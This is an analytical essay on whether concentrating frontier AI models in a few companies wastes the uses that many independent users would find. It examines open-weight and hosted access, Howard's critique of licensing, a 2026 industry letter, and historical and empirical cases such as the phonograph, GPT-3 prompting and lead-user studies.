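# Concentrating the most powerful AI models in a few hands, and the argument from decentralised creativity

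## The argument and what it is about

The decentralised-creativity argument is a case for making the most powerful AI models widely available. Its supporters hold that the few companies building these models cannot foresee all their uses, that many independent users will find more by trying the models on their own problems, and that concentrating the models in a few hands is therefore harmful. Opponents want a few companies or governments to keep control of the strongest models, because wide release could give anyone dangerous abilities.

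The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can attempt almost any task a user can describe in words, from drafting a contract to finding a flaw in a program, and nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

### Weights, access and three kinds of concentration

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

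Most users have hosted access to a model rather than a copy of its weights. They send a request to the developer's service, which runs the model and returns an answer. The developer can log the request, refuse it, raise the price or close the account.

A developer can also use restricted release, giving hosted access only to chosen organisations or users. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale and reserved Claude Mythos 5.2 mostly for organisations that had passed its verification programmes. It describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

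An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a prominent recent example. The developer of such a model cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", which in the strict sense also requires the information needed to rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

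A free download can still be hard to run. Kimi K3's weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, by the estimate in Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, and they need a server with several specialised processors. Under Moonshot's licence, a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains. A small firm that wants K3 will probably rent it from a hosting company, much as it would rent a closed model, but it can choose between hosts and move the model to its own machines later.

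"Concentration" can mean that a few actors develop the models, have access to them, or control other people's access. In practice, the three do not always occur together, as these models show.

| Model | Who developed it | Who can use it | Who can cut a user off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Mostly organisations that Anthropic has verified | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Paying customers in general | Anthropic |
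| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Anyone with the hardware, or any host's customers | A host, for its own customers; nobody, for a copy on the user's own machines |

Development is equally concentrated in every row, since a single company trained each model. Cost explains much of this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars and notes that running a finished model is vastly cheaper. Few organisations can afford to develop such a model, but a great many can afford to run one, so access depends largely on what the developer or a government allows.

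### Where matters stand in December 2026

The leading models are closed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and Alibaba released one too. According to TecAdmin, all these models are available only through hosted services. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, gives a rough idea of how models compare, though it measures users' preferences rather than capability. In its ranking for 16 to 22 November, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google, Meta and Anthropic hold all of the top ten places. Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model, is 22nd.

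The gap in capability between open-weight and closed models is usually measured as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the level of the current best open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. On its index, which combines many tests into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 finding that the average lag was around three months. A difference of one month is too small to establish that the gap is growing.

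Newer figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching an open model's score and the open model's weights becoming public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release on 1 December.

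Such figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that poor service from the outside companies that host open models may exaggerate the gap on the private tests. Amazon (2026) published results consistent with this when it announced Ergo. On DeepSWE, a common software-engineering test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, whose data Amazon had kept out of training, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. This result is somewhat easier to believe because Amazon's own product, Ergo, scored 65.4 on those tasks, below closed rivals.

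The lag also varies by field. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than the general average. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Four months is a fair central figure for general capability, but the true gap is more likely to be longer than shorter.

The release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 changed what people could do with a downloaded model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody had done economically valuable work with R1, the Chinese open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They judge K3 and its Chinese rival GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue. K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular tests but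 far behind them in mathematics and in a British test of cyber capability, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

The release also did little to spread development. American officials and Anthropic accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, a technique known as distillation. If they are right, the strongest open-weight model of that summer depended on a closed one, and the few companies at the frontier matter even to people who never buy from them. Other developers have since released open models of their own. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo came a month later.

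Moonshot's reason for its choice amounts to the decentralised-creativity argument. In a statement quoted in Global Times' *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, the company said that for a technology this far-reaching, "a broad and open ecosystem is the best soil to nurture it".

### Howard's essay against licensing

Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller version of the argument in July 2023. The two dozen researchers, from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed that governments regulate frontier models before anyone deploys them. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and means of enforcement. They suggested licences for deploying such models, and perhaps for developing them, as one option. They called open release a potential public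 good, but thought it prudent to withhold the weights of models with potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe, because such capabilities can go undetected and copies spread quickly.

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, answered the white paper with an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The essay began as a "red team" review, a deliberate search for the white paper's weaknesses. Two of the white paper's authors gave him an advance copy, and a third helped him sharpen the critique.

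Howard argues that a model that can do almost anything is like a computer or a pen, in that no one can guarantee it will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore end up keeping the public away from the model itself. People will get a narrow service, and only the staff of the company that runs the model will have full access. They can fine-tune it, examine its internal workings and change its weights, while everyone else can do only what the service permits. Howard thinks licensing makes this worse, because a newcomer must ask permission before building anything as good as what the incumbents already have. His main fear is the imbalance of power that would follow, but he also argues that people with access only through "narrow portals" would have little of value to offer society.

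He proposes regulating the uses of AI, especially high-risk ones, and leaving model development unregulated. He hopes that wide access would bring in "the massive diversity and expertise of human society at large". He compares this to the Enlightenment gamble of giving everyone an education and a vote, and points to open-source software such as the Linux operating system, which once had many sceptics and now runs much of the internet.

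Howard's phrase about diversity and expertise comes from a passage about safety, and refers to people who identify and respond to threats, not people who invent products or cure diseases. He supports the claim about invention mostly with the history of open-source software. The comparison is imperfect because programmers who improved Linux had everything they needed to rebuild it, whereas people who download an open-weight model usually lack the training data.

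The paper he was attacking offers better support for his view of users. Anderljung and colleagues observe that users have shown "significant creativity" in drawing capabilities out of models that the developers did not expect. For example, users found that a model performs better if simply asked to reason step by step. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a developer must put a model in front of a million people before finding out some of what it can do. They conclude that developers should test more before release and keep monitoring afterwards, because users will uncover dangers as well. The two sides of the 2023 exchange therefore largely agreed that users discover things developers miss, but disagreed about what kind of access people should have and whether the harmful discoveries would outweigh the good ones.

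### The letter of July 2026

Three years later a large part of the technology industry took up the cause in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) reports that Moonshot had unveiled the model a week earlier and that policymakers in Washington were talking about a crackdown on Chinese AI. The signatories mention neither China nor Moonshot. They ask American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to pay for shared computing power, data and testing tools.

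They argue that American leadership depends on "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector", with factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms adapting models to their own work. They add that open weights increase competition, cut costs and free customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that others can modify the model in ways that are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

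*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that 25 companies and organisations signed at first, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Many of them stand to earn money from open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell more chips as AI is more widely adopted. CoreWeave and Together AI rent out machines for running models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in young companies, which would rather adapt a free model than pay frontier prices for every task. Amazon, another signatory, launched Ergo four months later.

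Google and OpenAI also signed, although their flagship models are closed. Signing required little of them, since the letter commits no company to releasing anything. Anthropic did not sign, but published its own position three days later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", along with its warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mozilla, which signed the letter, wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

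A commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it does not make a claim false, and the letter contains very little evidence. The signatories name no use of an AI model that outsiders found and its developer had missed. Scott raises a different objection, that wider use of downloadable models would leave corporate power unchanged. Of the three kinds of concentration, the signatories address access and control over access. For the third, development, they offer help with computing power and data, which might let more organisations train models, though probably not at the frontier.

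### The premises

Neither Howard nor the signatories set out their reasoning in steps. The numbered version below is a reconstruction, and the wording is not theirs.

1. A small group of developers cannot foresee all the valuable uses of a general-purpose model.
2. Dispersed users, meaning the many people and organisations outside the developer who try a model on their own problems, find valuable uses that the developer would miss.
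3. To find those uses, dispersed users need a kind of access that concentration denies them.
4. The gains from the uses they find outweigh the harm from the harmful uses that people find on the way.

If all four premises are true, concentration is wasteful. G is the value of the uses that people find only because access is wide, and H is the harm that happens only because access is wide. H is the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Premises 1 to 3 imply that G is greater than zero. Under premise 4, G is also greater than H, and the waste is G minus H.

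Each premise can fail while the others hold. If valuable uses are hard for anyone to find, a small group might be poor at foreseeing them and a crowd might be no better. Or users might be as inventive as Howard believes but need only an ordinary paid account. Premise 3 would then count against a restricted release such as Mythos 5.2, but not against Fable 5.2, which anyone willing to pay can try. Nobody can test premise 3 without first specifying the kind of access it refers to.

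The lag between open and closed models affects the size of G. If open-weight models reach a given level about four months after closed ones, users who lack the weights of a frontier model will still make many of the same discoveries, but a few months later. This holds only as long as some developers with strong models keep publishing weights, which none of them has to do.

Waste and danger can occur separately. If a company owns a drug and studies only one of its possible uses, patients who would have benefited from the others lose out, but nobody is in more danger than before. A company could also foresee every good use of its AI model, sell all of them at a fair price, and still hold more power than anyone could check. To conclude from the four premises that concentration is dangerous, a proponent needs a fifth premise, and there are two candidates.

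The first is that concentration takes away a defence, because wide access lets people find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Howard makes this point when he appeals to society's diversity and expertise, as do the signatories when they warn about single points of failure. It closely resembles premise 2 but concerns defensive uses rather than uses in general, so evidence about who discovers what bears directly on it.

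The second, about power, is that whoever controls the strongest models could dominate everyone else. This premise does not depend on premises 1 and 2. It could be true even if the developers were better than any crowd at finding uses, and evidence that users are inventive would not help establish it.

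## Why a small group cannot foresee all the uses of a technology

Taken literally, premise 1 is almost certainly true, since nobody could list all the valuable uses of even a kitchen knife. But very little follows from that. The premise counts against concentration only if it means that developers miss a large part of the value, or miss it for a long time. Economists and innovation researchers give several reasons to expect this, and a few well-documented cases help to test it.

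### What developers do not know

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of this difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning. He argued that no single person or body holds all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or where a commodity is cheaper than in the next town. A planner cannot gather this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together cases whose small differences matter to people on the spot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later added that people know more than they can put into words.

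Finding a use for an AI model means matching something the model can do with something somebody needs. The developer knows a lot about the model but little about these needs. For example, a clerk at a building firm may know that one supplier always puts the delivery date in the wrong box, but may never have thought this worth mentioning.

Hayek was arguing against an authority that decides for everybody what to produce. A company that sells general access to a model it hosts doesn't decide what the model is used for, since a clerk can open an account and try it on invoices. His argument therefore applies most strongly to developers who offer only narrow products or choose their users.

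Even a need that someone can describe may be hard to pass on. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, called such information "sticky" in a 1994 paper, *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*. He defined stickiness as the extra cost of moving a piece of information to a given place in a form that a given person there can use. Information can be sticky because it is a matter of skill, because there is a lot of it, or because the recipient lacks the background to understand it. Von Hippel expected problem-solving to move to wherever the sticky information is. One of his examples was the custom computer chip. Manufacturers' engineers used to design each chip from a customer's description, which meant repeated exchanges about what the customer wanted. Some manufacturers then gave customers tools to do that part of the work themselves.

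A model that takes instructions in ordinary language is a tool of the same kind. Users can see what is wrong with an answer and change the request, without explaining their trade to the developer. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor whom von Hippel helped to supervise, points out that trial and error is expensive for a research department but cheap for someone who already does the task all day. He also makes the stronger claim that the AI laboratories do not know what they have built or which tasks their models suit best. His reasons are that nobody is sure what the models have learned from their training data, and that it often takes an expert in a field to judge an answer. These are good reasons to expect the laboratories to be ignorant of uses in law or nursing, but they are weaker for programming, which developers do themselves every day.

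### Too many combinations, and too little money in most of them

Some uses need several abilities at once. Suppose that a model has 50 separate abilities, such as translating, reading a chart and checking a sum, and that a use combines three of them. The number of possible combinations is

50 × 49 × 48 ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 19,600.

If each combination might serve any of 800 occupations, there are 19,600 × 800 = 15,680,000 cases. A team of 100 testers, each trying ten cases a day for 250 days a year, would test 250,000 a year and need about 63 years to finish. A million users would have to try only 16 cases each, if no two tried the same one.

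The figures are invented, and they show less than they seem to. Abilities do not come in countable units, most combinations are worthless, and a million real users would repeat one another constantly. A sensible team would also start with large occupations and obvious needs rather than work through the list in order. The arithmetic shows that a small group could not search exhaustively, but it leaves open whether a well-chosen search would find most of the uses that matter.

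Developers may also see a use but not build a product for it because the product would be unprofitable. Suppose a use is worth $100,000 a year to all its users combined, and a developer could charge them a fifth of that. The developer would earn $20,000 a year from a dedicated product that might cost $300,000 to build, test and sell. Five thousand such uses would be worth $500 million a year in total, but the developer would have no reason to build products for any of them. A user may be able to get the same result by spending a few afternoons writing a careful request.

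Howard founded a company, Answer.AI, on this idea a few months after his essay against licensing. Howard (2023) said in *A new old kind of R&D lab* that the company would work on problems that "may be too small for the big labs to care about" but that matter a great deal when added together. This argument concerns incentives rather than foresight. It is also weaker against a developer that sells general access, because that developer earns something from every small use without knowing that the use exists.

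### The phonograph and the electric light

Edison foresaw many uses for the phonograph, although it is the standard example of an invention whose inventor misjudged it. In *The Phonograph and Its Future*, an 1878 article for the North American Review, he expected people to use the machine to dictate letters, listen to books, learn to spell and keep the voices of dying relatives. He also foresaw talking dolls, clocks that announce the hour, and recorded speeches and telephone calls. He wrote that the phonograph would "undoubtedly be liberally devoted to music". But he admitted that he could not say where its uses would end, because something minor might extend them the next day.

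Edison ranked the phonograph's uses wrongly, calling letter-writing and other dictation its main utility and designing the standard machine for that purpose. He treated the loss of sound quality, the one flaw he could hear in his recordings, as "a non-essential in the practical application". That was reasonable for a business letter but much less so for a song, though he expected to solve the problem eventually.

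The business market disappointed Edison. According to a scholarly history, *From Talking Machines to Music Machines*, the recordings were fragile and hard to understand, sales were low, and he turned to other ventures. An improved phonograph won only limited acceptance as an office machine in the late 1880s. Late in 1889 Louis Glass, the manager of the Pacific Phonograph Company, put a coin-operated phonograph that played a single song in a saloon. Recording History's *The Cultural Impact of Recorded Music* reports that Glass had two such machines, and that each took about $1,000 in five months at five cents a play. That is about 20,000 plays per machine, or roughly 130 a day. The US National Park Service's audio guide to Edison's recording equipment describes this as a market that neither Edison nor his rivals had thought practical.

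The change was more gradual than the story suggests. Jonathan Sterne, a historian of sound, writes that frustrated phonograph merchants were already turning from business customers to coin-operated machines in 1890. Yet in November of that year the Columbia Phonograph Company told a trade magazine, *The Phonogram*, that it was frequently renting out new office machines. It had between fifty and sixty office machines in the Capitol in Washington alone, alongside more than a hundred profitable coin-operated ones. Sterne adds that the coin-operated trade lost its promise in the first decade of the twentieth century.

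Eleven years passed between Edison's article and Glass's phonograph in the saloon. Poor recordings explain some of the delay, since a machine that barely reproduces speech will not sell many songs. The rest seems to be a failure to see which use would make money. Glass worked outside Edison's laboratory, but he was in the phonograph trade, so he was not an ordinary customer. The case supports the view that someone other than the inventor may spot the best use, but not necessarily that finding it takes many people.

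Howard prefers a comparison with electricity. In his account, Michael Faraday showed how to harness it in 1831, but people did not know what products to make with it. Howard quotes a letter in which Faraday himself wondered whether he had found anything valuable. In 1876 Edison set up a laboratory to work out what products to make. Howard thinks AI is now at a similar point, with a new source of power and few products that make life dramatically easier.

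The electrical case also contains the best counterexample to premise 1. In *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, which Howard commissioned to assess his plans for Answer.AI, Eric Gilliam describes how Edison's small team developed electric lighting. Many scientists accepted that an electric bulb could work but claimed to have proved that it could never be economical. Edison disagreed, and planned the generator, underground wiring and power station along with the bulb. His team had to solve more than a hundred technical problems, and rejected over six thousand specimens of plant fibre and other materials before settling on bamboo for the filament. They had the system running within two years, and it was profitable by the end of the sixth year.

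One man's ideas directed most of that work, and he was right about an enormous market when much of the scientific establishment was wrong. He did not have to foresee electricity's other uses, such as refrigeration and television, which Gilliam gives as examples. But a sceptic could fairly say that a small group identified the use that justified building the network, and that later uses depended on this. Howard's plan for Answer.AI fits this reading fairly well, because he wanted a very small team of gifted generalists. But he agrees with the decentralised-creativity argument that such teams should work outside the companies that build the models.

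### What OpenAI expected of GPT-3

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company's forecasts for GPT-3 went wrong. OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers hosted access to the model in June 2020. It had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, paying particular attention to influence operations, which are organised campaigns to mislead the public. It therefore built its rules and detection systems around risks such as misleading political text and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software.

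OpenAI then caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It had failed to anticipate some of these, and had not expected others to be so common. The misuses included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles. In a trial, the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

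OpenAI gave no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how far its forecast was off or how many of the misuses were entirely unforeseen. Its account also concerns misuse, which some people take as a reason for caution about release. The account is still useful evidence about foresight, because the company had tried hard to predict what people would do and had strong reasons to get it right. Like Edison, OpenAI erred partly in how it ranked the uses, since it had listed some of the misuses but expected them to be rare.

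### Players who taught GPT-3 to show its work

The step-by-step prompting that Anderljung and colleagues mentioned is often cited as an example of outside creativity. In the usual account, players of a text game found the method before researchers published it, and the dates support this.

In the game AI Dungeon, players type what they want to do and a language model writes what happens next. One version ran on GPT-3. GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems when asked for the answer outright, but users found that it could reach the answer if they set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates this discovery to July 2020 and credits players of the game and early users of OpenAI's hosted service.

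Writing out the steps helps because GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If it has to start with the answer, the whole calculation must fit into one pass. The written steps serve as scratch paper. Gwern illustrates the gain by supposing that a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *P*, so it solves the whole problem with probability *P*ⁿ. On a five-step problem, a model that is 90% reliable on each step will succeed about 59% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable about 95%. Anything that makes the individual steps easier therefore has a large effect on the final answer.

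OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, about two months before the date Gwern gives. The exact month comes from Gwern, who was writing about GPT-3 at the time, but *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021) confirms the year. It credits 2020 posts by Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who had experimented through AI Dungeon. It adds that users had shared most of the successful techniques on blogs and social media, in too many places for anyone to feasibly collect them all.

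In early 2022, researchers at Google published the paper that made the method famous as "chain-of-thought prompting". Some users had already known for about a year and a half that GPT-3 was more capable than people had thought. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, therefore overstates the delay when he treats the 19 months he counts between the GPT-3 paper and the Google paper as the time it took to learn this.

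Reynolds and McDonell also suggest that the developers missed it because standard tests required a verdict in the first word of the answer, which left no room for reasoning. They also found that OpenAI had underestimated how well GPT-3 could translate. OpenAI reported that one version of the model scored 22.4 for translating French into English when the request contained no worked examples. Reynolds and McDonell got 33.3 by writing the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, around the French sentence. That was higher than the 27.9 they got with OpenAI's format and ten worked examples. However, they tested only this one task, and on a smaller version of the model their simple request did slightly worse than the ten examples.

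The episode is limited evidence for premise 1. Step-by-step prompting is a technique rather than a use, although it made the model useful for problems it had previously failed. According to Gwern, several groups also rediscovered it independently, so OpenAI would probably have found it before long. The players brought the discovery forward by perhaps a year or so.

Developers make such discoveries too. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report on a talk by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research. While training GPT-3, OpenAI found that the model could speak Italian and write programs in Python, which no one had expected. The company learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript, but that is a fairly short step from writing programs in Python.

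### How much of the value developers miss

Cases like these are a biased sample, because wrong predictions make better stories than correct ones and people retell them more often. Edison's misjudgement of the phonograph's main use is far better known as a lesson about forecasting than his correct judgement about electric light. Even his list of uses for the phonograph looks good if one counts those that eventually appeared, since people did come to buy recorded books, talking toys and a great deal of music.

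A fair test would start with a set of technologies chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers would write down the uses each developer named at launch, wait some years, and work out what share of the eventual value came from uses that the developer had named and ranked highly. Neither Howard nor the companies behind the open letter of July 2026 offer such a test for AI.

How much of the value a small group can find depends heavily on how that value is spread among uses. Take the 15.7 million cases from the earlier example, and suppose that the best is worth $1 million, the second best half of that, the third best a third, and so on. The top 1%, about 157,000 cases, would then hold roughly 73% of the total value, and the team of 100 testers could try all of them in under eight months. If every case were worth the same, the testers would find 1% of the value with the same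 effort. Real uses are probably closer to the first pattern, since a few broad tasks such as writing and programming matter to many people.

That favours the developers, but only if they know which cases belong at the top. Edison and OpenAI both produced long, sensible lists but put the wrong items first. The evidence therefore supports a fairly modest version of premise 1. Developers can name many of the uses that will matter, but they are unreliable at judging which will matter most, and they pass over small uses because there is little money in them.

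### Watching users instead of predicting them

A developer with a hosted service may not need to foresee uses, because it can see what its customers do. OpenAI learned about medical spam this way and changed its rules and detection systems in response. By 2025 developers were studying their users on a much larger scale. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, finding information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up about 4% of messages.

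Anthropic has a comparable system called Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries and names the groups, so staff can study patterns without reading the conversations. Programming was the most common use of Claude, but Clio also found people interpreting dreams, analysing football matches and asking for crossword hints. Nobody had to predict these uses for Clio to find them. A developer that can run such a system every week has a much better chance than Edison had of noticing that customers want something unexpected.

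This is a strong objection to premise 1, but it concedes much of premise 2. The logs contain new uses only because users have already found them, so a company that relies on watching its users needs a large and varied group of them.

Proponents of wide access can also reply that a developer sees only the uses it has allowed. As a small example, OpenAI capped the length of answers and could not observe what people would do with longer text until it ran a trial without the usual limit. The uses a developer sees also depend on its product. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa et al., 2025) matched Claude conversations to a list of occupational tasks and found that about 37% involved computing and mathematics. The study sorted conversations differently from the ChatGPT research, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is probably too wide for that alone to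 explain it, and each company was mostly seeing the people its own product attracted.

Logs are also a poor guide to rare uses and to how valuable a use is. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups with too few users, so a method that a single clinic had invented would not appear. A conversation may end without any sign of how much time the answer saved. The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts but not business customers, who may have the most valuable uses and often insist on confidentiality.

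A developer's usage logs show only part of the demand for its model. They record refused requests, so the developer can see some of the demand for uses it forbids. But they contain nothing from people who never ask because they expect a refusal, or from people who have no account. The problem is therefore worst when release is restricted. Anthropic can learn a great deal about how verified organisations use Claude Mythos 5.2, but its logs don't show what everyone else would have tried.

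## Whether many independent users find more uses

Premise 2 holds that dispersed users find valuable uses that a developer would miss. The simplest reason to believe it comes from probability.

### The odds of a find

Suppose that *n* people look for one particular use of a model. Each finds it with probability *p*, and one person's success makes no difference to anyone else's. Each person misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

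1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of a laboratory's 100 staff independently has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a particular use for a model, the chance that they all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If 100,000 outsiders each independently have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a hundred times lower, the chance that they all miss it is only about 1 in 22,000.

The outsiders are nearly certain to find the use only if they search independently. Real users are only partly independent, because they read the same guides, copy requests from the same social media posts and give up at the same obstacles. If the 100,000 outsiders copy one another so much that they are equivalent to only 1,000 independent searchers, their chance of finding the use drops to 9.5%.

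| Who searches | Separate searchers | Chance for each | Chance that someone finds the use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory staff | 100 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| Outsiders, fully independent | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.99% |
| Outsiders, copying a little | 10,050 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Outsiders, copying heavily | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |

The outsiders can be useful without matching the laboratory, because the gain from wide access, G, depends on what they find when the laboratory has failed. The laboratory misses this use 37% of the time. Independent outsiders would find it in nearly all of those cases. The heavy copiers would find it in 9.5% of them, which adds about 3.5 percentage points to the overall chance of a find. Extra searchers never lower that chance in this model, so premise 2 is easy to satisfy in a weak sense, and the real dispute is over the size of the gain.

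Assuming that everyone has the same odds of finding a use leaves out the best reason for wide access. Suppose a use depends on something only ward nurses know. Of the 100,000 outsiders, 50 are ward nurses with a 1 in 20 chance each of finding it, and nobody else has any chance, including the laboratory's staff. The probability that at least one nurse finds the use is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, even though the average outsider's chance is just 1 in 40,000. A developer who knew that nurses were the right people to ask could invite only those 50. Wide access is therefore most valuable when nobody knows in advance who is well placed to find a use.

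The formula also counts a use as found when a single person finds it. If the nurse tells nobody, one ward benefits.

### Why searching costs users so little

Von Hippel's research on user innovation, in which people develop new products for their own use, explains why so many people look for new uses. A use too small to be profitable for a manufacturer can still be worth developing for the person who needs it, and users already have a problem to work on and a place to test solutions.

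In *User-Innovators and "Local" Information*, Lüthje, Herstatt and von Hippel (2005) studied this among mountain bikers. Riders who came up with improvements to their equipment mostly drew on needs they had encountered in their own riding and on skills they already had from a job or hobby. Testing took very little extra effort because they were riding anyway.

Such searches require few resources because each rider looks for solutions close to what they already know. A thousand riders with the same background would tend to look in the same places, so the search becomes broad only if the riders differ. The independence condition therefore applies here too, which suggests measuring a model's user base by the variety of its users' work as well as by their number.

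Users are less reliable at spreading what they find. Von Hippel observed that many give their innovations away, since they don't sell the product and lose little by sharing. But they also gain little from writing up a method for strangers. Mollick has also described employees who hide how they use AI because they fear that their employer will punish them or decide it needs fewer staff.

### Users' ideas against professionals' ideas

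Several companies have let researchers compare ideas from users with ideas from the companies' own staff. The best-known comparison, at the American manufacturer 3M, involved lead users. Von Hippel defines lead users as people who face a need well before most of the market and stand to gain a lot from meeting it.

To find lead users, a company team chooses a field and a trend within it, asks specialists who is furthest ahead, and then asks those people the same question. It invites the most promising of them to work on ideas with its own staff. *Creating Breakthroughs at 3M* (von Hippel, Thomke and Sonnack, 1999) describes how a team working on surgical infections consulted a theatrical make-up specialist, because make-up artists know about materials that stick to skin.

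*Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process* (Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, 2002) compared five ideas that 3M funded after using the lead-user method with 42 that the same divisions funded after using ordinary methods. The lead-user ideas had average forecast sales of $146 million in their fifth year, against $18 million for the others. All five would have started a major new product line, compared with only one of the 42.

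The differences are very large, but they rest on five ideas and on forecasts by 3M's own staff. Nobody assigned projects to the two methods at random, so more ambitious teams may have chosen the new one. The researchers also included von Hippel, who had developed the method, and Sonnack, who worked at 3M.

Even if the figures are right, they only partly support premise 2. The 3M teams tracked down a few unusually well-placed people, much like the developer who invites the 50 nurses, rather than opening their problem to everyone. A company that offers a model only through restricted release could do the same, provided it knew which trends to follow.

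Poetz and Schreier (2012), in *The Value of Crowdsourcing*, studied a group more like the crowd in the argument. A company that makes baby products invited ideas from users through a contest, and its professionals worked on the same problem. Executives rated all the ideas without knowing who had submitted them. Users' ideas scored significantly higher for novelty and customer benefit, and somewhat lower for feasibility. Users also supplied more of the top ideas for novelty and customer benefit than their share of the entries would predict. Moulvi (2013), in a summary with the same title, reports that only six of the 22 ideas rated highly novel came from professionals.

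Blind rating makes this a fairer comparison than the one at 3M, but the study covers only one company and a product that parents use every day. The executives' ratings are also only guesses about what would sell. The lower feasibility scores mattered little because most of the ideas were feasible anyway, but they would matter more for a product that is hard to engineer. A general-purpose model may resemble baby products in this respect, since a user can usually try a new request at once.

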